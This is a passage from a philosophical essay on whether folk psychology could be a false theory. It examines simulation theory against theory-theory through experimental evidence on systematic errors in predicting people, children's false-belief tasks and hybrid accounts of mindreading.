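Suppose the collapse argument succeeds and Ben's decision-making system is his tacit theory of decisions. The eliminativist says that folk psychology is seriously false. To see whether such a theory could be seriously false, it helps to start with Ben's predictions about himself, where the theory and what it describes are the same.

Ben imagines that a firm in Oslo has offered him a job, and he predicts that he would accept because he does so in imagination. When the offer comes, he is frightened and turns it down. His prediction was wrong, but he may have decided by the same principles both times. He had failed to imagine the fear, so his decision-making system started from the wrong inputs. If his prediction had instead failed because he had changed in the meantime, the system he used to make it would be a false theory only of his later self.

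It could be false of Ben as he is now only if his system worked differently off-line, for instance by giving distant rewards more weight in imagination than in his real decisions. Its off-line workings would then amount to false generalisations about those decisions. So Heal's guarantee is not absolute, even for one person. But Ben isn't bad at predicting people in general, as he would be if the two ways of working differed very much.

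The theory could more easily be false of other people. If Maya's mind works differently from Ben's, his decision-making system is a false theory of her, though still true of him. But the eliminativist needs a theory that is false of nearly everyone, including the people who hold it. If each person's theory is her own decision-making system, it is at least roughly true of her. Ben's could be false of most people only if he were very unusual or if people differed greatly from one another, and neither would show that there are no beliefs.

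All this concerns what Ben's system does, whatever one calls its states. Someone who writes out his tacit theory has to choose words for them. She could write that a system in states X and Y goes into state Z, which would be true of Ben but wouldn't mention beliefs or desires. Or she could write down the law of the practical syllogism, which is true of Ben only if X and Y really are a desire and a belief. If they are not, the law is as false of him as it is of Maya. Calling the mechanism a theory therefore doesn't protect beliefs from elimination, but it doesn't give the eliminativist an argument against them either.

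It may even make her position harder to defend. The criterion requires a separate state for each axiom. If Ben made his decisions with a network like the one Ramsey and colleagues trained, in which every connection affects many answers, he might have no such states. Heal asks what would follow if the brain turned out to be "a great connectionist tangle". By the Evans and Davies criterion, Ben would then have no tacit theory of decisions, and the collapse argument would fail. So an eliminativist who relies on such networks to show that there are no beliefs can't also count on finding a false theory in them, and would have to look for one outside the head, among the platitudes.

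## What systematic errors in predicting people show

Suppose Maya is about to look through the peephole of an Ames room, whose distorted shape makes a dog in one corner look much larger than a man in another. Ben can predict what she will see by looking first. He doesn't need to know how the illusion works, because it will fool him too. If he relied instead on what he knows about the sizes of dogs and men, his prediction would be wrong.

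Stich and Nichols accept that people sometimes predict one another by putting themselves in the other person's actual situation. They are less sure that this works when the predictor only imagines the situation, and in 1992 they proposed a test. If Ben predicts Maya's decisions by running his own decision-making system off-line, any quirk of human decision-making should affect his result as it affects hers, even if he has never heard of it. If he instead applies a theory that leaves the quirk out, he will miss it.

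Stich and Nichols call a prediction cognitively penetrable if it depends on what the predictor knows, or wrongly believes, about psychology. Predictions from a theory are cognitively penetrable, but predictions from a simulation are not, so "what you don't know won't hurt you", as they put it. If people keep failing to predict a quirk they have themselves, then, they are probably not simulating. Stich and Nichols gave three examples of such failures from social psychology and said they could easily add three dozen more.

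### Garments, suicide notes, tickets and mugs

In one of these experiments, a man in a shopping mall asked people to rate a row of garments, such as nightgowns, and let them keep the one they chose. He didn't tell them that the garments were identical. Most people who imagine this expect they would notice no real difference and choose at random. The actual shoppers strongly preferred the garments on the right, and virtually all of them denied that position had influenced them. Carruthers used similar findings to argue that people misreport their reasons, and Stich and Nichols use this one to argue that people also mispredict their choices.

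Another experiment concerned beliefs that outlast the evidence for them. The psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues gave people a test that seemed to show that they were unusually good, or unusually bad, at telling real suicide notes from fictitious ones. Even after the researchers explained that the results were fake, the participants went on believing them. People who had only watched someone else take the test and be debriefed held on to their belief about her even more firmly. One would expect both groups to drop the belief along with the evidence, and social psychologists had for a generation relied on debriefing to undo their deceptions. Short and Riggs (2016) report in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* that when Stich and Nichols asked students to predict what would happen, more were wrong than right.

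In Ellen Langer's 1975 experiment, a seller of one-dollar lottery tickets handed some buyers a ticket and let others pick one. On the morning of the draw, he tried to buy the tickets back. People who had picked their own asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Stich described the set-up to several large classes, and almost nobody predicted such a difference.

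Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, added a case in which people predicted their own choices. It relies on the endowment effect, the tendency to put a higher price on an object once one owns it. George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler showed a university class a mug with the school's logo. About half the students, chosen at random, imagined owning the mug and marked on a form whether they would keep it or trade it for various sums. Then every student received a mug and a second form, this time for real money. In one group, the students who had made predictions expected to trade at $3.73 on average but then wanted $5.40, so their predictions were about 31% too low. Students who had made no prediction wanted $6.46, which suggests that writing down a low price first had lowered the others' prices. Nichols and colleagues point out that a difference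 between the predictor's mind and the target's can't explain this error, since both are the same person.

### Whether choosing a ticket makes a difference

The lottery became the main test case after Nichols, Stich and colleagues repeated it with an extra step in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*. They found a price difference like Langer's. They then showed other people one of two videotapes, which were identical except that the buyer chose her ticket in one and the seller handed it to her in the other. Each tape stopped just before she wrote down her price, and showed her answering some grammar questions between getting the ticket and setting the price. Viewers used the same answer sheet to predict her answers and her price. Those who saw her choose did not predict a higher price.

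Anton Kuehberger and his colleagues then tried to reproduce the difference itself, but consistently failed in the four experiments reported in *Choice or No Choice* (1995). They concluded that the effect depends on some unknown combination of factors, and that until psychologists understand it better, they can hardly use it to measure how well people simulate.

Nichols and colleagues suggested that the participants' nationality might matter, since Kuehberger's were presumably Austrian and the others American. They also cited related findings, including one that people who drew a marble from a can without looking felt more able to influence its colour than people for whom the experimenter drew it. But their main reply was that it doesn't matter how easy the effect is to produce. It occurred in their own experiment, and their viewers saw everything that led up to it, so viewers who were simulating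 should have reproduced it whatever its cause. They also rejected the objection that a videotape gives too little information, because people predict each other well every day from less, as when they judge whether a driver will let them merge.

This reply assumes that choosing a ticket led people to ask more for it in the experiment. Prices seem to have varied a good deal from person to person, so the group that chose its tickets might have asked for more by chance, and nobody can predict a chance difference by simulation or theory. Four failures to find the effect elsewhere make this possibility hard to dismiss.

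The garment experiment has also become weaker evidence. In *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006) found that people prefer the rightmost object only in one spatial arrangement, and that others can predict this preference correctly if they have enough information to imagine the situation properly. They think their results support simulation theory.

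### Whether the predictors imagined the right situation

Goldman (*In defense of the simulation theory*, 1992) agreed with Stich and Nichols that simulation theory and theory-theory were the only serious candidates. But he and Gordon both argued that people can mispredict a decision because they have fed the wrong pretend beliefs and desires into a system that works properly. On this defence of simulation, which is the most common one, the way to improve people's predictions is to improve what they imagine.

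This could happen with the garments because someone who hears the story learns at once that they don't differ, whereas the shoppers had to look along the row and compare them. The suicide notes may involve a similar problem. A student who hears the whole story in a minute knows from the start that the test was a fake, so she never forms the belief that she is supposed to imagine keeping. The people who watched the experiment as it happened formed that belief and kept it.

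To explain the mug result, a defender of simulation theory would have to say that imagining ownership doesn't produce the attachment that real ownership does. Nichols and colleagues find this implausible. They argue that if people can't properly pretend to own a mug that is in front of them, it is a mystery how simulation ever gets anything right. But the students correctly expected to want a few dollars for the mug, and were wrong only about how many. Everyday predictions rarely need to be so exact. Ben has to predict whether Maya will order sushi, but not the most she would pay for it.

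Anyone can blame the inputs after a prediction has failed, which weakens the defence. The defence explains the failure only if someone changes the inputs and the predictions improve, as happened in the 2006 study. A theory-theorist could reply that a fuller description also gives people more information to apply a theory to. But people whose theory contained nothing about position would still fail to predict the preference for the right, however full the description.

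### Heal's appeal to rationality

Heal raised a more basic problem for the test. She agreed that ignorance of psychology shouldn't spoil a simulation, but pointed out that false beliefs can. If Ben wrongly thinks all devout Catholics expect to go to Hell for working at hospitals that perform abortions, he will start from a false assumption when he simulates a Catholic friend who is considering such a job. Even if he simulates her correctly, he may reject the result because someone who knows her well has told him the opposite. His beliefs can also interfere during the simulation, for example by making him angry or making him stop searching his memory before he reaches the consideration that will decide the matter for her.

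In 1997 Stich and Nichols accepted all this and withdrew their claim that simulation is not cognitively penetrable. Their concession gave simulation theory only limited help, because nobody could name a belief that had misled the people in the experiments, and Heal herself doubted that there was one.

Heal explained the errors by restricting mental simulation to rational transitions between thoughts. Owning a mug doesn't make it a better mug, so Ben won't come to want it more by thinking about its merits. Likewise, choosing a ticket doesn't make it more valuable, and fake evidence is no reason to believe anything. She argued that if people reach these states through processes that aren't rational, simulation theory never implied that others could simulate those processes. She did not require perfect logic, though, and thought simulation could also cover much of the reasoning people do under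 pressure, using short cuts and the habits of their communities.

Stich and Nichols objected that "rational" now meant no more than "predictable". They described two travellers who share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. The first traveller's flight left on time, but the second's was delayed and left only five minutes before they arrived. In a 1982 study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 96% of people said that the second traveller would be more upset, and they are probably right. Yet both men missed their flights, and neither could have done anything about it. Stich and Nichols couldn't see why the second traveller's reaction was any more rational than wanting more money for a lottery ticket one has chosen.

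Stich and Nichols's other example is a well-known puzzle about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who was active in social causes as a student. Most people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In informal trials, Stich and Nichols found that people were good at predicting this mistake.

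Heal has a fair answer about the travellers. A slightly faster car would have saved the second man's trip but not the first man's, so it makes some sense for the second man to be more upset. It is harder to find a similar answer about Linda that wouldn't also make it sensible to keep a belief after the evidence for it has gone. Until Heal says in advance which departures from logic count as rational enough, her restriction is compatible with any result.

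Stich and Nichols proposed to keep the restriction and drop the word "rational". On their version, pretend beliefs and desires engage some of the mechanisms that real ones do but not others, and only experiments can show which. They thought this the most plausible form of simulation theory so far. But it also means that their original test can no longer decide between the two theories. When people fail to predict some quirk, a theory-theorist can say that people's folk theory leaves it out, and a simulation theorist can say that it comes from a mechanism that pretence doesn't engage.

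They suggested looking instead at people whose decision-making is damaged. If these people use the same damaged system to predict others, their predictions should show matching errors. If they use a separate theory, they might still predict others very well.

### Errors that run in one direction

Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, revived the argument by looking at the pattern of people's errors instead of just the fact that they make them. She starts with a spiral waterslide that ends just above a pool. Many people think an inner tube leaving the slide will keep curving in the same direction, and almost nobody thinks it will curve the other way. Someone who tested a scale model might misread where the tube landed, but their errors would fall evenly around the right answer. Errors that consistently go one way suggest that people are using a false theory of motion.

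People's errors in predicting each other also follow a pattern: they usually expect too much rationality. Saxe cites Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, in which an experimenter told participants to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks for his mistakes. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks, but the participants didn't know that, and 26 of the 40 went on to the strongest shock available. When Milgram described the set-up in detail to fourteen Yale psychology students and asked how many people out of a hundred would go that far, the highest estimate was three.

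People sometimes expect others to be less rational than they are. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for various good and bad events in their marriage. The spouses tended to claim as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones. But they expected their partners to claim more for the good events and less for the bad. Students who didn't know the couples expected this self-serving bias to be even stronger. Kruger and Gilovich called the error "naive cynicism".

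Saxe accepts that wrong inputs can lead a simulation astray, but asks why they would be wrong in this particular pattern. She thinks people's beliefs about how minds work explain it. Errors in a consistent direction aren't enough to show this, because a simulation that always lacks the same ingredient will also err in one direction, just as a scale model whose slide is too smooth will send its tube out too fast every time. Short and Riggs try to identify the missing ingredient.

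Short and Riggs propose that people usually fail to simulate others' biases because the biases depend on feelings that the predictor doesn't have. The Yale students were calm, and Milgram had asked them to reflect carefully, whereas 14 of the 40 participants in the experiment showed nervous laughter or smiling, and 3 had uncontrollable seizures. Observers who watched through a one-way mirror and knew that the shocks were fake still could hardly believe what they saw. Short and Riggs reply that nobody was giving these observers orders. They add that people reason either quickly and intuitively or slowly and carefully, so someone who thinks slowly about a person who decided quickly is likely to predict her decision wrongly.

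This account is convincing for Milgram's results but less so for the suicide notes. Short and Riggs suggest that participants in that study kept their beliefs because their self-esteem was involved, but the beliefs of observers, who had no self-esteem at stake, persisted even more strongly. The order in which people learned the facts explains this case better than their feelings do.

Naive cynicism, in which people expect others to claim too much of the credit and too little of the blame, is the hardest case for simulation theory. Kruger and Gilovich suggest that people claim too much responsibility for both good and bad events because they remember their own actions more easily than their spouses'. Short and Riggs conclude that the predictors failed to simulate this effect of memory. But a predictor who left it out should expect her husband to claim his fair share of both credit and blame.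 Omitting a bias can explain why people expect others to be more rational than they are, but not why they expect a bias that others don't have.

They can't be projecting it from themselves either, since their own answers didn't show it. A simulation theorist could say that the wife gives her simulation a strong pretend desire to look good, but she would do so only if she already thought that her husband had such a desire, or that people in his position usually do. When the experimenters asked the students for their reasons, 83% explained, for at least one of the events, that people make claims that put them in a good light. People can invent reasons afterwards, as the shoppers did, but these reasons match the predictions, which simulation alone doesn't explain.

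### What children get wrong

Saxe also relies on an experiment by the psychologist Ted Ruffman. A four-year-old and an observer sit in front of two dishes. The round dish contains red and green beads, and the square dish only yellow ones. Both see a bead from the round dish go into a bag, but only the child knows that it is green. When asked what colour the observer thinks the bead is, children overwhelmingly answer "red".

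A child who projected her own belief would say "green", and one who simulated the observer successfully would say that he doesn't know. None of the children said "yellow", so they weren't guessing at random. Saxe thinks they were following a false rule, that someone who doesn't know something will get it wrong.

Short and Riggs explain the child's answer without Saxe's rule. To take the observer's position, the child has to ignore the fact that the bead is green. If she can't yet do this precisely, she will also suppress "green" as a possible answer, leaving only "red". This explanation would gain support if children with better control over their attention and responses made the mistake less often, since Saxe's rule gives no reason to expect that. For now, both accounts fit the children's answers.

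Stich and Nichols had used another childhood error in 1992, from experiments by Heinz Wimmer and his colleagues. A child and another person look into a box and agree that it contains only chocolate nuts. Out of the other person's sight, the experimenter moves one item from the box to a bag, but tells him about the move. The other person can easily work out that there is a chocolate nut in the bag. Children of four and five draw such conclusions themselves, yet most four-year-olds say that the other person doesn't know what is in the bag. Most six-year-olds answer correctly.

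Stich and Nichols argue that a simulating child would have everything she needed to work out that the other person knows there is a nut in the bag, because she knows that he has seen the nuts and what the experimenter told him, and she can make the inference herself. It looks as though she has learned a rule that people know what they see, but not yet that they can also know things by inference. This stored rule is a simpler explanation here than an extension of Short and Riggs's idea, in which she suppresses the fact that there is a nut in the bag and so can't infer it again. The children in Ruffman's study suppressed one of two possible colours, whereas this child would have to block a conclusion that follows directly from what she is imagining.

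### Errors that simulation would lead one to expect

If Ben saw this morning that Yama Sushi had closed, he may expect Maya to know it too, even though she has been away all day. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge, the tendency of both adults and children to assume that others know what only they know. Saxe grants that simulation theory easily explains the error, since Ben would start from his own beliefs and fail to set aside one that Maya doesn't share.

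Ross and his colleagues measured a related error in 1977. They asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large sign that said "REPENT", and then how many other students would agree to do it. Those who agreed thought 60% of the others would agree, and those who refused thought 27% would agree. These averages are 33 percentage points apart, so at least one must have been wrong by more than 16 points. A student who knows only her own answer has some reason to think others will answer the same way, but not enough to justify such different estimates.

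Short and Riggs consider this false consensus effect some of the best evidence for simulation, because people who show it treat others as more like themselves than they are. The students made a similar mistake about the mug. They didn't own one when they made their predictions, and they seem to have set the price from that point of view.

A theory-theorist could add the principle that other people mostly believe what I believe. Short and Riggs reply that if a principle describes a process, that doesn't show that anyone used the principle. They also think simulation explains the effect more simply, because a simulator starts with her own beliefs anyway.

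Stich and Nichols, however, had already described a mixed process. Suppose that Nichols, in the 1990s, wants to predict who Stich thinks would become president if Bill Clinton died. He could use a stored theory of how people draw conclusions. He couldn't learn from that theory whether Stich knows that the vice-president takes over, or that Al Gore is vice-president, so he would assume that Stich shares his beliefs. Stich and Nichols could think of no other serious proposal for how a theory-theorist should fill such gaps. Egocentric errors are therefore good evidence that people start from their own beliefs, but weaker evidence that they then use their own reasoning to make the prediction.

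These errors don't show that starting from oneself is a bad method. Westra, in *When is mindreading accurate?*, points out that almost everyone we meet agrees with us that dark clouds mean rain and about what day it is. People also spend much of their time with others who think as they do. The method fails when the other person thinks differently, and those failures are the ones psychologists notice.

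### What a theory behind the errors would contain

Saxe reports that by 2003 Nichols and Stich had partly given up their argument from error. They had noticed that people predict one another's inferences well but biased decisions badly, and suggested presuming that people simulate where their predictions are accurate and use some other method where they are not. Saxe disagrees because a theory made of rough shortcuts can also be accurate most of the time, which is why people would keep it. She prefers an account in which beliefs about the mind help choose a simulation's inputs and limit its conclusions. This fits naive cynicism well, since the wife believes that people with something at stake flatter themselves and imagines her husband accordingly.

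A mixed account of this kind damages the immunity argument, which requires that people predict one another without relying on claims about the mind. If Saxe is right, people rely partly on such claims, and some of them are false.

Only a few of these errors need to be explained by false claims in a theory people hold. Naive cynicism is the clearest case among adults, and four-year-olds' neglect of inference is the clearest among children. The shoppers' preference for the right, the prices of mugs and the obedience of Milgram's participants are at most things that people's theory leaves out, if they use one. The false claims are therefore a few generalisations about when people know things and when they are biased. An eliminativist has to show that folk psychology is seriously false, and collecting mistakes doesn't show that. Westra makes the same point about the accuracy of mindreading in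 general, noting that psychologists have described dozens of optical illusions but nobody concludes that people usually see wrongly. He adds that there is currently no reliable way to measure how often people are right about each other's mental states.

The false generalisations are also the wrong kind to support the eliminativist's claim that people have no beliefs or desires. Husbands who flatter themselves less than their wives expect still have beliefs, just as Maya still wants something if she wants pizza when Ben expects sushi. Even in the suicide-note experiment, the evidence of a large error in what people expect of one another was that participants still believed they were good or bad at the task. An eliminativist would have to redescribe that result, perhaps by saying only that participants continued to rate themselves that way. She could do this, but she would need some reason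 other than these errors for avoiding the word "believed".

Finding a much larger error wouldn't automatically give her that reason. *The Belief Illusion* (2015), which is sympathetic to the older eliminativists, notes an objection by Lycan and Stich that the eliminativists' arguments assume a description theory of reference. On that theory, as on Lewis's view, "belief" refers to nothing if nothing fits the description. If the word refers in some other way, such as through a connection with states people have long been talking about, people could be badly wrong about beliefs and still be talking about something real.

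## The information needed to simulate someone different from oneself

Maya is about to vote in an election, and Ben wonders whether she will choose candidate A or candidate B. When he imagines himself in the polling booth, he can't see why anyone would choose B. Then he recalls things Maya has said, and perhaps how she dresses, what she eats and what she watches in the evening, and he begins to doubt that she would see it his way. He might then take on some of Maya's ways himself, as an actor works his way into a part, and imagine voting as this different person, who may well choose B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this step in a similar example.

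Simulation theorists think that people make such adjustments only when they notice a relevant difference between themselves and the other person. Shaun Gallagher, a critic of simulation theory, doubts that this can work reliably when people's motives, beliefs and behaviour vary so much. The encyclopedia answers that people are very similar in how they perceive and reason, even if they believe and want different things. Ben can therefore predict Maya correctly if he changes his inputs. But if he gets the new inputs from general claims about people, part of his mindreading could be false.

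Stich and Nichols accepted Heal's point that a false belief can make the inputs to a simulation wrong. In 1997 they complained that simulation theorists had said too little about how people choose those inputs.

### Noticing a difference and choosing other inputs

If Maya has told Ben that she can't stand candidate A, he hardly needs any general views about voters to predict her vote. Predicting it is harder if he knows only that she has given up meat. He may think that vegetarians tend to support parties like candidate B's, which could easily be false. But this is a claim about diet and voting, so an eliminativist could accept or reject it without deciding whether vegetarians have beliefs.

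Gordon tries to show how far a simulator can get without general knowledge of how minds work. In *Deflationary Naturalism about Belief*, Bayer works through Gordon's examples using two hikers, Sam and Tom. Tom yells "Go back!" and runs. Sam follows, looks over his shoulder for something frightening and sees a grizzly bear. He now understands why Tom is running without having had to adjust anything, because he is afraid of the same bear. Gordon calls this total projection.

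In other cases Sam has to adjust the projection. If the bear is heading towards Tom but away from Sam, Sam can imagine the scene from Tom's position. If Tom runs from a Newfoundland, a large and friendly dog, Sam can imagine that it belongs to a dangerous breed. And if Tom is short-sighted and keeps walking towards the bear, Sam can imagine seeing only a blur.

Bayer objects that many other adjustments would explain Tom's behaviour equally well, and that Gordon never says how Sam picks one. He tries to help Gordon with a simpler case, in which a boulder hides the bear from Tom. People tend to look where others are looking, so Sam will look at the boulder too. But Sam can see both the boulder and the bear, so he will understand Tom only if he imagines being in Tom's position. Bayer thinks Sam has no reason to do that unless he already knows that people act on what they can see, and that what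 they can see depends on where they are.

Once Sam knows this, Bayer argues, he doesn't need to simulate Tom. He can reason that people avoid only the dangers they know about, that Tom doesn't know about the bear because he can't see it, and that Tom therefore believes he is safe. Bayer also cites studies of children. When asked which of two people knows what is in a box, most three-year-olds choose the one who has looked inside, but most can't yet explain how that person knows. They learn to explain it between four and five, and one study found a stage at which children could give such explanations but still failed a false-belief test like the one about Sally's marble. Bayer admits that this order doesn't by itself show that the explanations help them pass the test.

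Bayer's reasoning about the bear shows only that Sam could use a theory. Sam might instead imagine being in Tom's position out of habit. If people always began a simulation this way, they wouldn't need a reason each time, and the habit would be useful because position nearly always matters. Poor eyesight matters much less often, and hardly anyone begins by imagining blurred vision. Bayer's objection is therefore stronger in the case of eyesight, where Sam seems to rely on something he knows, such as that some people see badly and that Tom has left his glasses in the car.

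The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf calls this the problem of adjustment. It also arises when people have different values, as in the voting example. Changing position helps less in that case, because Ben could be in exactly Maya's position and still prefer A.

### Whether the actor's method avoids general knowledge

Gordon's comparison with acting is meant for cases like this. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that people can take on someone's facial expression without identifying the emotion behind it, and that the expression may be enough to change the decision they make in that person's role. They can also take on desires without classifying them as desires. Suppose that Maya winces whenever candidate A appears on television. If Ben imagines wincing along with her, he may come to prefer candidate B without ever thinking that Maya dislikes A.

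On this account, Ben needs fewer mental concepts than he does on Goldman's, but he still needs to know which of Maya's characteristics to adopt. Her wince is a response to the candidate, while her green coat probably has nothing to do with the election. Ben also lacks the script an actor has, and even with a script, two actors can play the same part as quite different people.

Gordon could reply that Ben's own mind supplies the connections. If Ben imagines worrying about the rent as Maya does, he may find that he likes B's promise to freeze rents, without needing a generalisation about tenants. This is plausible, and it means people can use simulation for part of the adjustment as well as for the decision that follows. But imagining the worry works only if it would affect Ben as it affects Maya. It also won't tell him how her diet is connected with her politics if he has never been drawn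 to either. The actor's method can therefore reduce the general knowledge Ben needs, especially knowledge he would have to express in mental terms, but he will often still need some.

### Keeping one's own mind out

Once Ben has chosen his inputs, he has to quarantine his own preference for A. Evidence from brain-damaged patients suggests that this depends on a general ability to inhibit one's own responses. *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think it is* (Saxe, 2009) describes a patient, WBA, with damage to the left frontal part of his brain. Dana Samson and her colleagues gave him tasks in which someone moved an object without a character's knowledge. WBA had trouble saying where the character thought the object was if he knew where it really was, but he could easily attribute a false belief if he didn't. He also failed a range of other tests of inhibition.

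In a later task, a neighbour watches through a window as someone hides a passport in a pizza box. While the neighbour is away, the person replaces the passport with scissors. The neighbour then returns and sees the closed box. The researchers asked what the neighbour thought was inside. The correct answer was a passport, but on almost all such trials WBA named the real contents, here scissors. Another patient, PF, who had damage to the left temporo-parietal junction, an area further back in the brain, mostly named what the box suggested, here pizza.

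Samson and her colleagues think that damage to this area impairs part of the concept of a mental state, or the ability to think about representations. A simulation theorist could explain PF's answers differently, since someone who imagined standing at the window now, but left out what the neighbour had seen earlier, would also say "pizza". WBA's errors are easier to interpret because he could understand that someone had a false belief, but couldn't keep his own knowledge from interfering. Quarantine therefore seems to be a procedure, and a procedure can't be false, even when it fails.

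Someone simulating another person also has to keep that person's beliefs separate from their own. De Vignemont and Mercier (2016) argue in *Under Influence* that if people simulate one another, they may mistake the other person's beliefs for their own, as well as the reverse. After an evening of trying to think like Maya, Ben might think slightly better of candidate B.

Nicholas Epley and his colleagues proposed in 2004 that people estimate what someone else perceives by starting from their own perception and adjusting it in steps. People stop adjusting when they reach an estimate that seems plausible, which is often too soon. In the team's experiments, participants took longer to say that someone else would perceive something differently than to say that the person would perceive it the same way. Their estimates were more egocentric when they had to hurry and less so when they had an incentive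 to be accurate.

These results fit the idea that people begin with no adjustment and that adjusting takes effort. They don't show how people adjust. A participant might have changed what she was imagining and simulated the other person again. Or she might have simulated the person once, or just noted her own reaction, and then used a rule of thumb to adjust her estimate, such as that fewer people will notice a joke than one expects.

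### Correcting the answer

Suppose Ben has made every adjustment he can think of, and Maya still chooses A in his simulation. He also knows that she has voted the same way as her sister for ten years, and that her sister has a poster for B in the window. As Heal pointed out, he may then overrule the simulation. To decide whether to overrule it, Ben needs some idea of how reliable his simulations of people like Maya are, and he could be wrong about that.

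People may also use simulation to correct the generalisations they have stored. For example, someone may know that Little Jimmy is happy every time he finds a dollar, and use this rule to predict his mood without simulating him. But if his sister has just lost the dollar and is in tears, Jimmy may not be happy. People readily recognise such exceptions, and it seems unlikely that they have a rule for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they notice exceptions by putting themselves in Jimmy's situation, even when they seem to be simply applying the rule. If this is right, people can predict one another well even with quite crude generalisations.

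### How the hybrid accounts divide the work

According to the encyclopedia, most researchers now think simulation and theorising both play important roles in mindreading, but the evidence doesn't yet show what each contributes. In the main hybrid accounts, the two processes have the following roles.

| Account | What people simulate | What stored information contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman (2006) | Many of the target's mental states, including decisions | A supporting role; choosing adjusted inputs requires mental concepts |
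| Currie and Ravenscroft (2002) | The central part of mindreading | Some predictions without any simulation, such as Jimmy's happiness |
| Heal (2003) | Rational transitions between states with content | The effects of causes that aren't rational, such as drugs |
| Nichols and Stich (2003) | The inferences people draw from what they believe | The central part of mindreading, including much of what people use to predict decisions |

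Goldman's account is hard to test because he says only that people "often" mindread by simulation. He raised this objection himself, asking "How often is often? Every Tuesday, Thursday, and Saturday?" He answered that it was too early to demand more precision. Currie and Ravenscroft suggest judging how important an ability is by what happens when someone lacks it. This approach is better because its results could count against simulation theory, but simulation theorists have never said how badly mindreading would have to suffer to support the theory.

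Heal's division is clearer, but it separates rational from non-rational processes, and much of the information Ben needs to adjust his simulation is about what Maya values. He may need that information even if her reasoning is perfectly rational.

Nichols and Stich (2003) accept that people use their own reasoning to predict what others will infer, but they still give the central role to stored information. In 1997 they had sketched such a hybrid only as a possibility. Suppose Maya learns that candidate A plans to cancel the night bus. On the 1997 sketch, Ben adds this to her other beliefs, reasons from them off-line, and concludes that she will expect to be stranded after her late shifts. He then predicts her vote by applying stored principles about how beliefs and desires lead to decisions, along with a list of exceptions, rather than by using his own decision-making system.

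Stich and Nichols rightly insisted that people who can reason from pretend beliefs can't necessarily make decisions from pretend beliefs and desires. People do seem to make some decisions about imagined situations. For example, someone might plan to walk home if she misses the last bus. But she is still pursuing her own goals, so her planning doesn't show that people can make decisions based on someone else's goals.

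Velázquez Coccia (2016), in *Una critítica al criterio de correción para distinguir entre tipos de procesos*, criticises Nichols and Stich's proposal for a general way to tell which method someone has used, which is to presume that accurate predictions come from simulation. One reason to doubt the proposal is that simulating someone requires adjusting for how they differ from oneself. Ben could simulate Maya and get her vote wrong because he had misjudged what she cares about.

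### Similar and dissimilar people in the scanner

If people simulate only those who resemble them, they might use different parts of the brain to judge people who don't. In 2006 Jason Mitchell and his colleagues tested this by scanning participants' brains as the participants judged the opinions of two strangers, one liberal and one conservative, as well as their own. A lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, responded more when participants judged the stranger who was more like them, and a higher part responded more when they judged the other stranger. Since the lower part also responds when people judge themselves, the researchers took the result as evidence that people use themselves as a model for people like them.

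Saxe accepts that people use some of the same brain areas to judge themselves and similar others, but denies that this supports simulation theory. To simulate someone's laziness, people would have to reuse whatever makes them lazy themselves. The studies only recorded what happened when people attributed traits to themselves, and judging yourself to be lazy is different from being lazy. People might use the same stored ideas about laziness to judge both themselves and similar others.

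Saxe proposed a better experiment, in which participants acquire a belief or desire in one trial and attribute the same one to someone else in another. She reported in 2009 that nobody had run it. Her objection seems right, and it limits what the 2006 result can show about adjustment. People may well treat similar and dissimilar people differently, but they could be using different information for each, without reusing their own decision-making for either.

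### Autistic and non-autistic people

Ben can adjust for Maya's politics if she reasons roughly as he does. But changing the inputs won't help if her mind would produce a different result from the same inputs. He may also misjudge her inputs if she shows her feelings differently than he does. Psychologists have long described autistic people as having difficulty understanding other people's minds. If some of this difficulty comes from a mismatch between minds, non-autistic people should have trouble understanding autistic people too.

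Rosanna Edey and her colleagues reported evidence of this in 2016. They asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move triangles to act out interactions such as one character mocking or coaxing another. Other participants then tried to identify what the movements expressed. Non-autistic participants did worse with animations made by autistic people than with those made by non-autistic people.

This fits simulation theory, since a non-autistic observer who asked what she would mean by such a movement could easily get it wrong. But theory-theory can explain it equally well, because someone who had learned her theory of mind mainly from non-autistic people would probably also misread people who moved or expressed themselves differently. Autistic participants also had no corresponding advantage with animations made by other autistic people, which they should have had if similarity were all that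 mattered.

In 2020 Catherine Crompton and her colleagues had 72 people pass a story from person to person in chains of eight. Each chain was all autistic, all non-autistic or mixed. The mixed chains lost details faster than the others, which suggested that the two groups had trouble communicating with each other, not that autistic people communicated badly in general.

In 2025 Crompton and her colleagues published a larger study with 311 participants at several sites, and this time they found no significant difference in how much information the three kinds of chain passed on. The larger study deserves more weight, and it counts against the view that a mismatch generally makes communication between the groups less effective. It doesn't show that autistic and non-autistic people can simulate one another accurately, because someone can repeat a story correctly without working out what the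 storyteller thinks or feels.

Even if Edey's result holds up, it shows a difficulty that either theory of mindreading could explain. To adjust for it, non-autistic people would need accurate information about how autistic people express themselves, and asking autistic people might be the easiest way to get it.

### Which part of a hybrid could be false

The information people use to adjust a simulation includes many claims that could be false. Most of them, such as claims about how vegetarians vote or how autistic people express amusement, would give eliminativists little support if they were false.

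Principles about perception are closer to what the eliminativist wants to attack. Sam assumes that Tom doesn't know about the bear because the boulder hides it. If nobody knows or believes anything, a principle about who knows what applies to no one. Sam could still make much the same prediction from the behavioural principle that hikers rarely run from bears hidden behind boulders.

The eliminativist's case is strongest if the sort of hybrid that Stich and Nichols sketched in 1997 is correct. If people predict decisions by applying stored principles about how beliefs and desires lead to action, and those principles are seriously false, then folk psychology is a false theory even on the internal reading. Her case is weaker on the other hybrids because the predictor uses his own decision-making in place of these principles, though on Goldman's account he still applies the concepts of belief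 and desire.

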